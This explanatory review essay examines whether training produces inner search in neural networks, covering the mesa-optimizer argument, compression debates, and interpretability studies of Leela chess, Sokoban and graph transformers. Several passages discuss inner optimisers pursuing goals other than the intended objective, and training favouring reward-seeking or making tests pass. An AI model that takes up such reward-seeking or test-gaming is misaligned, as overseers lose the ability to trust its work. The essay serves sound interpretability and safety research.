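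Extra search time is useful only if there is a way to distinguish good results from bad ones. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search with language models, concludes that search works best where a reliable check exists, as in mathematics and programming. Researchers in that field also train models on the solutions that search finds, much as AlphaZero is trained.

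Learned guidance, such as Stockfish's evaluation of positions, loses much of its value when the goal changes. The rule that scores finished games sets AlphaZero's goal, so engineers could change that rule and train a new network with the same loop. However, the original chess training took 44 million games and nine hours on more than 5,000 specialised chips. That much computation might be worthwhile for a goal that will matter in millions of games, but for a goal that comes up once, it would usually be better to run a search guided by a rough heuristic derived from the problem itself.

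## Whether training should produce search inside a network

Engineers wrote AlphaZero's tree search by hand and trained only the network that guides it. But training could also produce inner search, which is search carried out by a network's own learned computation, if searching helped the network score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument for this possibility. It calls a network that searches a "mesa-optimizer", to distinguish it from the training process, which is also an optimiser. The possibility matters for safety because programmers choose the training objective, but an inner search would be directed at whatever goal training happened to give it.

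Good results alone don't show that a system searches. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle. The cap's designer searched for a shape that would work, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

### Search as compression

When a task needs very complicated behaviour, a network could store the right response to every situation, or it could store a method for working the responses out, which usually takes much less space. For example, a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the training data contains only one maze.

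Wentworth argues that training indirectly favours behaviours with short descriptions, because more settings of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce them. Suppose a network has 1,000 yes-or-no parameters. A behaviour that depends on 100 of them leaves the other 900 free, so 2^900 settings produce it, compared with only 2^800 for a behaviour that depends on 200. If both behaviours score equally well, training is therefore much more likely to arrive at the simpler one.

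Wentworth adds that varied tasks strengthen the case, because a network that has to do well on all of them can save space by using a few general pieces instead of many specialised ones. He expects these pieces to include ways of generating heuristics and a search that accepts many goals, partly because such a search can call itself on subproblems.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the effect of variety with a small model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend on N environments, and each environment needs completely different behaviour. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x). Training divides what is left among the environments, so the total for each one is

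(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, each bit of inner search takes 50 bits to build, and the network has room for at most 10 bits of search. With 10 environments, each one gets 100 bits if training builds no search and 60 if it builds the full 10 bits. With 1,000 environments, each one gets 1 bit without search and 10.5 with it. On these numbers, search is worthwhile when there are more than 50 environments.

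This argument depends mostly on the assumption that every environment needs completely different behaviour. If one rule is good in all 1,000 environments, training doesn't have to be divided between them. The Blocksworld network that handled 488 blocks without searching had learned something like such a rule.

Hubinger and colleagues were also cautious about when search would appear inside a network. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce search for that game. Gradient descent works in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may not improve the score at all, so training might never produce a complete one. They also expected any penalty on running time to favour stored heuristics, because work done during training doesn't add to running time.

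### Vendrov's objection

Vendrov's objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* is based on running time. He agrees that the shortest program for a task is usually some form of search, but doubts that training selects for the shortest program. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of a program's simplicity, counts only its length and ignores how long it takes to run. By that measure, shuffling cards at random until they are in order is an excellent way to sort them, even though sorting twenty cards would take about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average.

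Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than computer time. In deep learning, as Vendrov describes it, engineers instead fix the amount of computation in advance, for example 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training then adjusts the parameters to give the best answers within those limits. Computation used for search can't be used to run a better set of rules, whereas large networks have plenty of parameters for storing such rules.

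A commenter replied that simple behaviours correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, a version of the argument from free parameters. Vendrov answered that the argument needs further assumptions. In a model that is just one grid of numbers, nearly every setting gives a different behaviour, so simple behaviours have almost no advantage. He believes gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which is different from having a short description.

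The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found support Vendrov's argument. Llama3-8B learned hundreds of overlapping patterns instead of the school method for subtraction, even though that method fits in a few lines and a language model sees an enormous variety of sums. Borrowing forces the school method to work through several steps in sequence, while the patterns can all operate at once.

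Vendrov concedes that search could still win in domains with few regularities for shortcuts to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. He also accepts that evolution selected for short descriptions, because a genome has to specify a brain indirectly. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so the fact that evolution produced human planners is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears.

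### Directions between a thousand places

Suppose a neural network has to give directions between 1,000 places, each with roads to four neighbours. It could store the next road to take for every pair of start and destination. There are about a million pairs, and picking one of four roads takes 2 bits, so the table needs about 2 million bits. The network could instead store a map and search it for a route. Naming a place takes about 10 bits, so listing the four neighbours of every place takes 1,000 × 4 × 10 = 40,000 bits. The search program is short, but it may have to check all 4,000 entries before it finds a route.

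| | Table of next steps | Map and search |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2 million bits | 40,000 bits, plus a short program |
| Work to choose the next road | One look-up | Up to 4,000 checks |
| Entries to correct when a road closes | At least 500 or so | 2 |
| Storage for a million places | 2 trillion bits | 80 million bits |

The map takes one-fiftieth of the space, as the compression argument implies, but up to 4,000 times the work. Two million bits is very little for a network with billions of parameters, so Vendrov's side has the stronger case at this size. With a million places, the table takes 250 gigabytes, and training would need to cover a trillion pairs of places to fill it, whereas the map requires learning only two million roads. The map is also far easier to correct when a road closes. The smaller table's million entries point along 4,000 road directions, two for each road, so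 an average road appears in about 500 entries. Closing it makes those entries out of date, along with some entries for routes that join the road later.

A neural network could find routes on a real road map without search. It could store the position of each place, at about 20 bits each, and take whichever road points most nearly towards the destination. For 1,000 places, this needs only 20,000 bits, and each choice of road takes four comparisons. The rule would go wrong at rivers and dead ends, but the network could learn the worst exceptions. Storing the positions and the rule takes fewer bits than storing the map, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't always favour search. Search has the advantage when roads connect places at random, because a road's direction then doesn't show whether it leads closer to the destination, and no short rule can replace the map.

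### The limit set by a fixed number of layers

The 4,000 checks are less of a problem if the network can do many of them at once. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. It can do a huge number of calculations at once within a layer, but each layer can only build on the results of earlier ones. One layer could mark every place that is one road from the start, the next could mark those two roads away, and so on. The network could cover longer routes in fewer layers by doing this for every starting place at once. If one layer has worked out which places lie within two roads of each other, the next can combine those results to cover four roads, and the layer after that can cover eight. Ten doublings cover routes of about 1,000 roads, though the network then has to keep track of a million pairs of places.

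Even with doubling, longer routes need more layers, and a trained network can't add any. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work on this limit. A single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC^0, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Theorists expect general search to fall outside this class. The limit applies to problems of unlimited size, so a deep enough network can still search small maps.

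Layers also reduce how much space search saves. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own parameters, so if a search uses the same routine in twenty layers, training has to produce twenty copies of it.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on depth. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token gives it another pass through all its layers, with the earlier text as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer that writes t tokens can carry out any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Nwadike and colleagues add that the number of written steps must be allowed to grow with the difficulty of the problem, since any fixed number would bring the limit back.

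Vendrov's objection is weaker than it was in 2022. A model with 50 layers can take 50 sequential steps in one pass, but 500,000 if it writes 10,000 tokens. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that memory would favour inner search because it allows more sequential steps. Search must still give better results than other uses of the same computation, but much more computation is now available for it.

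### Many drives, or a little search

Even a network with enough time to search might not be organised around a single search with a single goal. In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed an alternative called shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on behaviour that becomes active in situations like the ones it formed in. For example, when a baby happens to grab a juice pouch, the resulting reward strengthens the tendency to grab pouches that are in sight. As the child learns to predict more of the world, the same shard can lead the child to favour a plan to fetch juice from the next room. An adult has many shards, and which ones influence behaviour depends on the situation. Turner and Pope expect trained AI agents to develop in a similar way.

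Wentworth thought that shard theory's picture could probably be ruled out for AI, because "a spread of situationally-activated computations" takes more space to describe than a search with a simple objective. That reply is only as strong as the case that training favours short descriptions. Shard theory is also partly compatible with general-purpose search, which takes its goal as an input, so many drives could use the same planner at different times. It conflicts mainly with the idea that one fixed goal lies behind all the planning.

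Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the systems that matter will use retargetable search. He regards the idea that they will as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also argues that a model that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of its ability would lie in whatever produced those plans.

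If the quality of plans follows a bell curve and the model can judge them perfectly, the best of ten plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. Comparing ten plans is therefore useful and takes little computation, but comparing a million takes 100,000 times as much work for about three times the gain. Improving the process that suggests plans would often be a better use of computation.

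Wentworth replied that Shah was treating search as guessing and checking, when methods like relaxation can guide a search towards good plans without examining many candidates. Shah accepted that the objection about how much computation search needs doesn't clearly apply to a system that splits a problem into parts and searches for a solution to each. He still expected networks to be heavily tuned to the domains they train on, with search playing a minor role. Neither had much evidence from real networks at the time.

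### Small transformers trained on graphs

Since then, researchers have trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. These tasks are simple enough for researchers to work out what the network has learned, but they can't show what a large language model does.

Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) studied a network trained to take a list of all the links in a tree and write the path from the root to a given endpoint. It had learned to work backwards from the endpoint, moving up the tree one parent at a time as the input passed through the layers. It also built other pieces of path in parallel and joined them. Working backwards avoids any choice between branches, because every point in a tree has only one parent. The number of layers limits how far the network can get.

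In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. The graphs had one-way links, and a point could have several links leading into it. The researchers measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps the network must examine to find the goal. When they made the training graphs by joining points at random, most examples had a look-ahead of only one or two. The trained network did badly on examples with a look-ahead of five, although the training data included some.

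They then built a balanced training set, in which every look-ahead up to 20 was equally common and obvious shortcuts didn't work. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect on all three kinds of test graph, each with up to 41 points. A network trained only on look-aheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The training behaviour was similar when they replaced the links with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

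Saparov and colleagues changed individual connections inside the network and traced the effects to see how it found paths. The results suggest that it uses the doubling method. For every point in the graph, it stores a set of points that can be reached from there, and each layer merges these sets into larger ones. This is a search procedure that works for any start and goal, but it doesn't produce complete routes and compare them, so it fits Wentworth's idea of search better than Vendrov's, although finding paths is a narrow class of goals.

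Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the network write out a search step by step made the task easier, but the network still struggled as the graphs grew. The team concluded that standard training is unlikely to produce reliable search in larger transformers, and that other training methods might be necessary. One candidate is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it in a setting where the network has to discover the tree by exploring, with no instructions on when to try a new branch or turn back.

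The way a network gets extra computation can also determine whether it learns to search. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on 400,000 problems. Each problem was a list of statements of the form "A is B", and the network had to choose which of two candidates followed from a given starting point. The training problems took three to six steps, and the test problems took seven to twelve.

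| Version | Extra computation before answering | Results on longer problems | Main method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | Poor | Counting links into the candidates |
| Pause | Six filler tokens with no meaning | Poor | Counting links into the candidates |
| Chain of thought | A written proof | Worst | Counting links around the first step |
| Full latent | Six internal states, with the problem still visible | Good | Partly search-like |
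| Bottleneck latent | Six internal states, which are all it can use to answer | Best | Forward search |

In the two latent versions, the network feeds its internal state, a list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of turning its intermediate results into words. Neither version was trained on worked solutions.

All five versions did fairly well on problems of the length they had trained on. Three of them relied heavily on shortcuts from patterns in the training data, where correct candidates tended to have fewer links leading into them and the first step on the correct path had a recognisable pattern of links. When the researchers redirected links to reverse these patterns without changing the right answer, the versions that relied on them made many more mistakes.

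To test whether the bottleneck version searched, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that differed in two links, which were enough to swap the correct and incorrect candidates. They copied one internal state from the network's run on one problem into its run on the other. Copying an early state could change the answer when the changed links were near the start, but only later states had this effect when the links were further along the path. This is what one would expect if the network explores outwards from the starting point. Eight of its twenty components were enough to reproduce 91 per cent of its choices on longer problems. With those eight disabled, the network matched its original choice 53 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

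Length explains only part of the gap on longer problems, because the researchers built those problems by a different procedure that gives both candidates exactly one incoming link, which disables the most useful shortcut. The experiment still shows that extra computation doesn't guarantee search. The chain-of-thought version had room to write out every step and was trained on correct proofs throughout, but it learned to guess the first step from local patterns. In the latent versions, the same layers process each state in turn, so the network can reuse one copy of a search routine instead of needing several. The compression argument should be strongest for this kind of design, though two versions of one small network are limited evidence.

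### Varied training and strategies that transfer

Language-model developers now use reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during such training. The framework quantifies the training pressures that spread a trait, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

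One such argument is that varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward up to 100,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick can earn a reward at most 100 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn one up to 100,000 times. Training can therefore favour the general strategy even if it starts out rare or does slightly worse than the best local trick in each environment. Hubinger and colleagues' model includes the same division by N.

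*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one strategy of this kind, reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what will earn a high reward and then does it. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, a model that is less likely to reason about reward at the start of training needs more varied training for that reasoning to dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

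The toy model applies to any strategy that works across environments, which could be a simple rule such as looking for the tests and making them pass. A process that can plan for any new goal it is given is also useful in every environment, so the same pressure should favour it. This supports Wentworth's argument about varied tasks without assuming that training favours short programs, which Vendrov disputed. It doesn't fully answer the point about how much computation search needs, since a search that runs out of computation before it finds a plan gets no reward.

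## What has been found inside networks that play chess and Sokoban

Researchers designed the graph tasks so that they could recognise a search if training produced one. Networks that play chess or Sokoban are a more realistic test, because their training rewards good play without specifying how the network should achieve it. They are also small enough to study in detail. The chess network in most of these experiments has 109 million parameters, and the Sokoban network has 1.29 million. Both games have exact rules, so researchers know what a plan would look like and can check whether it works.

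### Probes and activation patching

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model, usually little more than a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict something from those activations, such as which way the player will push a box ten moves later. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the activations contain that information.

A probe's success alone proves little, because the probe may have computed the answer itself from traces of the input that survive in the activations. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random parameters, and comparing the results. Even a probe that passes this check may have found information that the network never uses.

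In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used one probe to predict the direction in which the player would next leave each square and another to predict the directions of the boxes. The first scored 72.3 out of 100 and the second 86.4, on a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions. The researchers then edited the activations to make each probe predict a different direction. The player's move changed to match only 7.1 per cent of the time, while the box's movement changed 49.3 per cent of the time. Although the probes' scores are fairly close, the network relies far more on the information about box directions than on the information about player directions.

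Activation patching tests for causal effects without needing a probe. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical inputs, copy the activations at one location from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the output changes a lot, the network was using information stored at that location. Cheng and Zhang used this method when they copied internal states between pairs of problems. The two inputs have to be well matched. Removing a queen from a chess position, for example, would change activations almost everywhere, so patching would reveal nothing specific about look-ahead.

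### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without its usual tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. The final score for a move depends only on the activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved in them.

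They needed positions in which looking ahead would matter. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a best line at least three moves long, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and every puzzle that Leela itself got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

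For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position by changing one small detail, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network, so that patching would isolate what Leela was doing that the weaker network couldn't.

They measured the effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between a move's probability and the probability of all other moves. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, which one would expect to matter, patching the strongest of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

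The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square in the middle, and the first move's landing square at the end. Something must therefore carry information from h4 to g6 partway through. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and one of Leela's 360 heads, L12H12, often linked the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control such links, and the researchers set only the one for this link to zero. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

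Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. "Knight heads", for example, link squares that are a knight's move apart. To compute what a rook could do from h4, a network would need its rook heads there. In puzzles with best lines longer than three moves, the researchers took the piece that makes the third move and blocked its heads from carrying information out of the square it lands on. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

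A probe on Leela, given the first move, identified the third move's landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained copy. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that the network represents a move two turns ahead and uses it to choose the current one.

The evidence comes from unusual positions, however. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares different lines, so their results don't show that Leela searches in the narrow sense.

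### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether the same network looks further ahead. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's landing square also affected the choice of the first move. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. A probe identified its landing square more often than a probe on an untrained network did, but with low accuracy, and Cruz suggests that seven moves is near the network's limit.

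Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 responded most strongly when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player's next move landed on a different square. This held whether the pattern occurred at the start of the line or two or four moves later. Reusing one mechanism at different depths is more like following a line of play than storing a separate rule for each depth. But the network seems to have several mechanisms for different kinds of position. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and another head is more active in lines that don't. When all three moves of a puzzle landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

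Cruz tested whether the network compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gives about equal probability to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This would be expected if the network compares the two lines, because the prospects of each would then affect the choice between them.

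In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network. They broke its activations into thousands of simpler features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as the squares that a player's bishop can reach. They then suppressed features one at a time to trace which ones contributed to each candidate move. Different candidates depended on largely separate, parallel pathways.

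In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability of the checkmate to features that were connected with a pawn on g2 and gave too much weight to defence.

On the narrow definition, Leela's network therefore does a little searching. It scores every legal move, and in some positions a move's score depends on what could follow it. Cruz's experiment is the better evidence for this, because disturbing the later part of a line changed the choice of first move. Parallel pathways alone would be poor evidence, since a network that judged each move by simple rules could have them too.

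### Solutions found and then overridden

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of examples in the Leela network that Jenner's team had studied. They used the logit lens, a method for finding the move a network would play if its remaining layers added nothing. The moves improve in later layers. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the unprocessed input to 1,117 after the twelfth layer and 2,268 for the full network.

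In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some middle layer but was later overtaken. Sandmann's team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using much the same selection rules as the original study, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network, once the correct first move had been played, gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50 per cent. Failure to find the rest of the line therefore can't explain the mistakes.

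Some middle layers might have found the correct move by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found look-ahead working much as usual. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

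The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. To find out why, the researchers scored the moves that each layer favoured, using the king-safety and threat measures from an old version of Stockfish. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave more weight to safety. The researchers then adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

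That figure overstates how much of the adjustment's effect was to uncover existing solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that the original network had got right. Some of the gain must come from bolder play, which suits puzzles. But the adjusted network recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, nearly twice the rate for those that no layer had solved, so the adjustment also seems to remove something that was suppressing correct answers.

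Leela's training target does not explain the forgotten puzzles. Its policy network learns to match the results of a tree search, as AlphaZero's does. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles and found that 93.1 per cent of its simulations went to the correct move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, where preferring safe moves would usually have been good.

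The network also has the information needed to correct most of these mistakes, because it estimates who will win from any position as well as giving move probabilities. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose, so a search that only compared those two positions would have picked the correct move. The network's final choice therefore doesn't come from a consistent search, even in the narrow sense, because it mixes the results of look-ahead with learned preferences that can outweigh them. The forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, but the tests of their cause covered only this one.

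### Plans inside the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues has more time to work out a plan than Leela's network does. It runs through its three layers three times for each move, feeding the result of each pass into the next, and keeps its activations between moves, so a plan can develop over many moves. Each layer preserves the layout of the board, with a separate set of activations for every square. The network had no built-in world model or planning procedure, but after a billion steps of training it solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

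Repetition seems to make up for having few layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared related Sokoban networks with about the same amount of computation per move. Those that carried their activations forward did best with two to four layers, while those that started fresh at each move benefited from more.

A search program outside the network still solves more of the hardest Sokoban levels than the network alone, if it has enough time. Guez and colleagues found that a larger version of their network solved 80 per cent of these levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network of the same type solved 94 per cent but took ten hours.

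In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this design. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either happens. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used only the board. Combined across squares, the predictions from the network's activations usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

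Over the first few moves of a level, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. If an obvious route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plan steadily became a better predictor of the player's later moves.

The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never steps here" to the activations for the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route and finished the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. A similar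 experiment made the player push a box the long way round 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns.

These results are stronger evidence than the probes alone, because editing the decoded plan changed what the player did over a whole level. But the account of how the plan forms came mostly from looking at examples.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and found that it planned far ahead. A probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Letting the network process the opening position for six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. In the levels it newly solved, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan was ready.

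The network had also learned to gain extra time. The player sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Plans improved about 60 per cent faster per step during these circles than at other times. Forcing the player to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced much of the circling. These results suggest that most of the circling gives the plan time to develop, though a few circles may be accidental.

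### How the network extends and prunes its plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the procedure from the network's weights. Each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. Many of the channels can be read without a probe. For example, a high value on a square in one channel means that the player will push a box to the right from that square.

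The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold planned movements. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier computation lowered the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't due to there being more path channels.

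The network uses these channels to build a plan as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends each route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which gives another route a chance to grow.
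4. If two routes would push the same box in different directions from the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger one is left.

The researchers tested the last two steps by interfering with them. In one large level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. In another, a box could reach its target by two equally good routes. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active and the network failed to select one.

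Steps 2 and 3 contain part of a world model, since they represent where a push takes a box and which pushes are impossible. They also treat every square alike, so in principle they should work on a board of any size. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its output layer fits only that size, so the researchers replaced that layer with a simple probe. On a 40-by-40 level, the values along each route still faded after 10 to 15 squares, before the two ends could meet.

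Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 fixed this, and the network solved the level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at that setting.) This repair followed from the explanation, so its success is good evidence for the explanation. The same change increased the largest zig-zag level the network could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. However, these levels were all built by hand, and the network's success on large boards is inconsistent. In the 2024 study, without the change to the weights, it solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within ten by ten squares, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both directions.

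In one experiment, researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to reach the target. The network chose the longer route. It doesn't seem to compare lengths, and normally favours short routes only because they connect first.

Whether this counts as search in the narrow sense is therefore debatable. The 2024 study used a similar definition and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. The researchers couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the levels that benefited most from extra time weren't the ones where A* expanded the most states.

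By 2025 researchers had found competing routes inside a network that plays Sokoban, and a mechanism for choosing between them. They likened a route's strength to an estimate of its value, and called the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that searches. But the network compares fragments of a few routes by their strength, and doesn't calculate what each complete plan would achieve. It ranks low on Vendrov's scale because it compares so few candidates.

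The network fits the broad definition better. It takes the positions of the targets and returns a plan for reaching them, even for arrangements of walls that are new to it. Like the grocery shopper, it uses constraints to rule out bad options instead of listing complete plans. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

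### One game and one kind of goal

The broad definition also requires a wide range of goals, which neither network has. Leela's network receives a chess position but no statement of a goal, so it can't be asked for the quickest way to lose a queen, even though the rules of chess would be the same. The look-ahead experiments all used winning lines, so they don't show whether L12H12 and the other heads could serve a different goal.

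The Sokoban network does take a goal as input, but only as a set of marked squares. Nobody can tell it to keep one box away from a wall, or to finish with as few pushes as possible. Its method also depends on the game's layout. A plan can be drawn on the board, and each push moves a box to a neighbouring square, so the network can build plans by passing values between neighbouring squares. Planning a trip around a crowded calendar has no such layout. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design, but they regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

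The narrow range of goals is weak evidence against Wentworth's prediction, because he expects general search to come from training on varied tasks, and each of these networks trained on one game. The Sokoban result is also weak evidence against Vendrov, because randomly generated levels resemble the random mazes in which he accepted that search could win.

Chess is a better test of their disagreement because it is full of regularities that rules can capture. Leela's network still learned to look ahead, which shows that ordinary training can produce some look-ahead even where good rules are available. It also learned a bias towards safety that sometimes overrides the result of that look-ahead, so look-ahead is only one of several influences on its moves.

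## Planning and search in language models

Leela and the Sokoban network can each pursue only the kind of goal found in its game. Users give a language model its goals in words, so they can ask the same network for a sonnet, a proof or a plan for moving house. If ordinary training has produced a general-purpose search anywhere, it is most likely to be in a language model.

A language model could run such a search within a single pass through its layers or in its written reasoning. It makes one pass for each token, and during that pass it could work out where a sentence is going before it writes the next word. In its written reasoning, it could try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. Researchers can read the written reasoning directly, but to study a single pass they need probes and patching, which they also used on the chess network.

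### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning, because a writer who doesn't think of the ending early may find that no rhyming word fits. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, in a paper published online in the Transformer Circuits Thread. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

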